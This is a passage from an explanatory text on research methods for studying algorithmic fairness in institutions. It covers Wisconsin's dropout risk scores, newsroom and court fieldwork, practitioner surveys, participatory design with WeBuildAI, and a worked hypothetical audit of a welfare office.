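Whether the labels helped anyone is a harder question, because high-risk pupils differ from the rest in many ways besides the label. Perdomo and colleagues therefore looked only at pupils near the border. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled a pupil high risk if the total was below 0.785. A pupil with a score of 0.754 was therefore high risk, and one with 0.756 only moderate, although their prospects were practically the same. The comparison has three steps:

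1. Keep the pupils whose adjusted score is within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. This left 1,888 pupils.
2. On each side of the cut-off, fit a straight line through the graduation results.
3. Measure the jump between the two lines at the cut-off.

In symbols:

Y = α + τH + βx + γHx

Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time, H is 1 if the pupil was labelled high-risk, and x is the distance from the cut-off. τ is the jump, and the other terms describe the two lines. The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off, which is plausible here because the state calculated the scores centrally.

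The high-risk label raised graduation rates by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. A moderate label instead of a low one raised them by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have helped a good deal or not at all.

These estimates are also narrower than the effect of the whole system, because they only compare pupils near the cut-off who have different labels. If counsellors ignored the labels and worked up from the lowest score, pupils on either side of the cut-off would get the same help, and the jump would be zero even if the scores were useful. Perdomo and colleagues ran another test meant to detect this kind of effect, but it was also inconclusive.

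An audit used the same records. The scores underestimated all pupils' chances of graduating, but more so for white pupils. Among pupils who graduated at a rate of 80%, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would therefore reach white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk. That is unfair to non-white pupils if a flag brings help. But some former pupils interviewed for The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) saw the label itself as the harm. "You're already labeling them," one said. Graduation records can't show which view is right.

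Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on school and district data, such as cohort size, average maths scores and local income. They compared the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk under each model, the same share that the state labelled high risk.

| Riskiest 11% of pupils | Model with individual facts | Model with school and district facts only |
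|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | about 1.1 | about 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual model is better at finding future dropouts, but that may not matter. An intervention that adds 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating would be wasted only on pupils whose chance is already above 95%, and both groups are far below that. Each group is 11% of the 40,000 pupils in the test set, or 4,400 pupils, so helping either one would produce about 220 more graduates. The state could also help schools directly, with smaller classes or better buildings, without labelling any child. Five schools, where over two-thirds of pupils were Black or Hispanic, accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

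This is a strong case against paying for individual scores in Wisconsin, but it assumes that help works equally well for both groups. If help works best for pupils who are furthest behind, the individual model has an advantage. School targeting also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils had a predicted chance of graduating below 90% under the individual model but were not in the school model's riskiest group. A theoretical follow-up, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), finds that expanding the capacity to screen people does more good than improving the prediction, unless the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

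According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Wisconsin gave schools no set instructions for acting on a score and collected no systematic data on the help that followed. The weak result could therefore mean that schools did nothing or that what they did failed, and someone would have had to observe the schools to find out which.

### Fieldwork

In participant observation, a researcher spends weeks or years in a workplace, working with staff or sitting beside them as they work, asking about what they have just done, and taking notes. The method can show how staff use a model's score, what they think it means and what they do when they distrust it.

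For *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Angèle Christin observed newsrooms in Paris and New York, where software counts each article's readers, and gathered material on criminal courts in the United States and France, some of which use risk scores. *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford News, 2017) gives the total as five newsrooms and four courts. Managers in both fields described their organisations as data-driven, but many writers, judges and prosecutors avoided the tools. They stalled, gamed the numbers or openly criticised the tools. A former prosecutor told Christin that the output is only as good as the input, "and the input is controversial".

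Comparing such different workplaces helps test why people ignore their tools. Both judges and journalists did so, which makes it more likely that professionals protect their own judgement than that the reason lies in the law or the courtroom. In later work with Sarah Brayne, Christin compared courts with police departments. Police departments are strictly hierarchical and enforced the use of predictions more firmly, while courts left more to individual judges. The same unfair score could therefore do more damage in a police department.

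Fieldwork can also correct a misreading of records. Judges interviewed for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* invoked scores selectively, to justify harsh decisions that helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. When a judge detains a defendant with a high score, an auditor working from records will count the decision as following the tool, even though the judge may have used the score as an excuse.

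Christin describes two problems that every fieldworker faces. The first is knowing when to stop. Fieldworkers usually look for people likely to contradict their findings so far, and leave when new visits only repeat what they have already found. The second is that people respond to who the researcher is, so two researchers in the same office will hear different things. Explaining this helps readers judge the findings, though it doesn't remove the bias.

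Researchers have to negotiate access to study fairness inside an institution. A state interior ministry in Germany had to authorise the fieldwork for *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing*, which followed crime predictions from the analysts who made them to the patrols that received them. The study involved about 75 hours in the field over a year and 47 interviews. In the Netherlands, the childcare benefits scandal and other scandals made some public bodies warier of researchers, and *Paper vs. practice* relied on what was available from court hearings, public documents, meetings and conversations by the coffee machine.

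For *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) interviewed 33 people at an Ontario college between May and August 2023, observed a meeting about data and read internal documents. A single data scientist built the college's models with commercial software that chose the algorithm automatically. Advisers saw each student marked red, yellow or green, but not the probability behind the colour. McConvey and colleagues later used the college's records to test fairness adjustments.

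McConvey and Guha found that nobody was responsible for checking whether the model was biased. A director on the advising side said of the data team, "I trust that [they] are doing that." The data scientist relied on the software's automatic check and could respond to a problem only by trying different inputs. The data scientist also would say only that the model's accuracy was "more than half". That means little, because if 70% of students finish, a model that predicts success for everyone is right 70% of the time.

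An audit of error rates would have missed two problems. The best predictors for new applicants were a combination of age, programme and the season in which they applied, but advisers couldn't explain why, so they didn't know what help to offer. And although the college decides which programmes start in winter, a red label led only to action aimed at the student.

The study provides less evidence about what happens to students, since only four of the 33 interviewees were students and only one was an adviser. Most of the evidence comes from managers, analysts and teachers. McConvey and Guha argue that the system increases surveillance and worsens inequality, but they did not test the data or the model for bias, so these claims are better read as hypotheses. The later study of the college's records tested part of the claim about inequality.

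### Interviews and surveys

Interviews without observation cover more institutions in less time. They are a good way to learn what people know, what they need and how they explain their choices. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) draws on interviews with 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. It found that research on fairness and transparency did not fit the constraints these people worked under. One unmet need was a way to notice when the meaning of data from elsewhere changed, for instance because another agency had started recording something differently.

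A year later, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published a similar study of industry, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners. They found that product teams often wanted help collecting better data, whereas researchers had mostly written about correcting models. Both studies predate the EU's AI Act and today's language models, but they helped turn researchers' attention towards institutions. More recently, *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) used 11 interviews with public-sector staff to map who makes which fairness decisions, and at what stage of a project.

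A survey can measure how common a practice is if the sample is good enough. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) asked people working on machine learning and public health in the Netherlands what they do about fairness. They first interviewed four experts so that the questions would use familiar terms, then collected 73 usable responses. Of the respondents, 84% said they would accept some loss of accuracy for fairness, but only 14% had used formal fairness metrics, and 81% said they did little or no monitoring of fairness. About half said their organisation had no training on fairness.

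Altamirano and colleagues sent 105 invitations and also advertised the survey openly, so nobody can calculate a response rate, and they don't present the percentages as estimates for the whole field. The likely biases make the low figures more believable than the high one. People who care about fairness are more likely to answer such a survey, and respondents may want to look conscientious. Both tendencies would exaggerate how much people do. The 84% figure is based on an answer that is easy to give, and nobody observed whether these researchers give up accuracy in practice.

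### Participatory design

In participatory design, the people whom a system affects help decide how it works. WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, used this approach for a non-profit that matches donated food with organisations that can use it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and employees each helped build a small model of their own priorities, such as keeping journeys short or serving poor neighbourhoods. For each donation, the system counted the models' outputs as votes on which organisation should receive it.

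The voting rule, called a Borda count, gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. Suppose four models rank a nearby pantry, a school and a distant shelter, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. The donor's and the volunteer's models rank the pantry first and the school second. The recipient's model ranks the shelter first and the school second, and the employee's ranks the school first and the shelter second. The school wins with 5 points, against 4 for the pantry and 3 for the shelter, although only one model ranked it first.

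Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs, and the resulting rule distributed food more equitably. The method also offers a way to settle whose values to put into an objective, though someone still has to decide who takes part and how much each group's vote counts.

However, consultation may change nothing. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation that classed consultation as tokenism when participants had no power to affect the result. Critics of AI projects have made the same complaint. Amsterdam, for example, continued with its welfare model after the Participation Council told it to stop. Such consultation can do harm if officials cite it as proof of consent. A researcher can guard against this by asking, before the first meeting, which decisions participants can change and whether they can reject the system.

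### One study of a welfare office

These methods work best together, as a hypothetical example shows. A welfare office handles 20,000 claims a year and uses a model to flag 10% of them for investigation. An advice centre has complained that the quarter of claimants who need an interpreter get worse treatment.

The researchers first agree with the office that they may publish without its approval and that it must keep every score, decision and reason until the study ends. They then spend two months interviewing and observing staff. They reach claimants through the advice centre, because people who depend on an office may be afraid to criticise it. This fear made it hard for Amnesty to find Danish claimants willing to talk.

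In the office, the researchers learn that caseworkers record a missing document as a "problem" with the claim, and that claimants often miss the deadline because interpreters come only once a week. An audit based on the old records would have counted these delays as wrongdoing. The researchers ask staff to record missing documents separately for a year before the audit begins.

Investigating flagged claims shows which flags were wrong, but not how many problems the model missed. So reviewers also check a random sample of 300 unflagged claims from each group, with no consequences for the claimants. They find problems in 6 of the claims with an interpreter (2%) and 24 of those without one (8%). The researchers use these rates to estimate how many problems the model missed among all unflagged claims.

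| | With interpreter | Without interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Flagged | 500 | 1,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 300 | 750 |
| Problems missed (estimate) | 90 | 1,080 |
| False positive share | 6% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| True positive rate | 69% | 41% |

The model flags the same share of each group, and wrong flags are only slightly more common among claimants with an interpreter. But the office catches 69% of the problems in their claims and 41% of the problems in everyone else's, a difference that only the random checks could reveal.

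Next, the researchers compare claimants just above and just below the threshold, as in Wisconsin. Those just above it are more likely to give up their claims, including people who turn out to be entitled to the money. An investigation can therefore do harm even when it ends in the claimant's favour.

A panel of claimants and caseworkers now chooses a remedy, which the office has already promised to test. The panel asks for a phone call in the claimant's own language, and two weeks to supply missing documents before payments stop. The researchers randomise the office's 40 teams rather than individual claimants, because caseworkers within a team share advice and would soon treat all their claimants alike. The outcome is the share of flagged claimants who lose money that independent reviewers think they should have received, which is currently 20%.

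With 50 flagged claims per team and a ρ of 0.02, a year-long trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 7 percentage points, from 20% to 13%. It could detect whether the calls help claimants with interpreters more than others only if the two effects differed by at least about 12 points. Studying fairness generally takes more data than studying averages, because it involves comparing two effects and one of the groups is often small. The researchers might run the trial for two years. They should return to the teams while it runs to check whether anyone is making the calls, because they will need to know this if the trial finds no effect.

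### Access and what it costs

Researchers need the office's consent for almost every step of this study, and offices that consent may differ from those that refuse. A confident institution is more likely to open its files, so published studies may miss the worst systems. Researchers also make concessions to gain access. To interview people in lending, Black and colleagues approached more than 100 and promised the 35 who took part not to identify them or their employers, so nobody can check a claim against a particular bank. McConvey worked full-time at the college she studied. This probably made it easier to reach vice-presidents, but colleagues may have been careful about what they told her, and an employee has more to lose from a critical paper than a visitor does. Journalists and campaigners are freer to criticise, but they may have to do so without the data, as Amnesty found in Denmark.

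### From one site to others

A finding from one institution is most useful elsewhere when researchers know what it depends on. School targeting works in Wisconsin because rich and poor pupils largely attend different schools, so a pupil's school predicts graduation well. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in Minnesota or Illinois, but they warn against applying it to places as different as New York City. Before deciding what to buy, another state can measure how well its pupils' schools predict graduation.

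An explanation of a gap is much more likely to apply at other institutions than the gap's exact size. The Ontario fieldwork gives any college a reason to ask who checks its model for bias, and the college may find that each department thinks another one does.

### When a study finds nothing

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. To distinguish between these, researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would matter. If a change of less than 2 percentage points in graduation would not matter in practice, a study has found a true negative only when its whole confidence interval lies between −2 and 2. Wisconsin's interval, from −2.0 to 11.6, is far too wide to meet that standard. It makes a large harm unlikely, but a large benefit is still possible.

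To narrow the interval enough, Perdomo and colleagues would have needed nearly 12 times as many pupils near the cut-off. Their data covered four years, so Wisconsin would have had to run the system for more than 40 years to collect that many. The same arithmetic applies to a study that finds no significant gap between two groups, so an institution that reports "no evidence of bias" should also report the largest gap that its data can't rule out.
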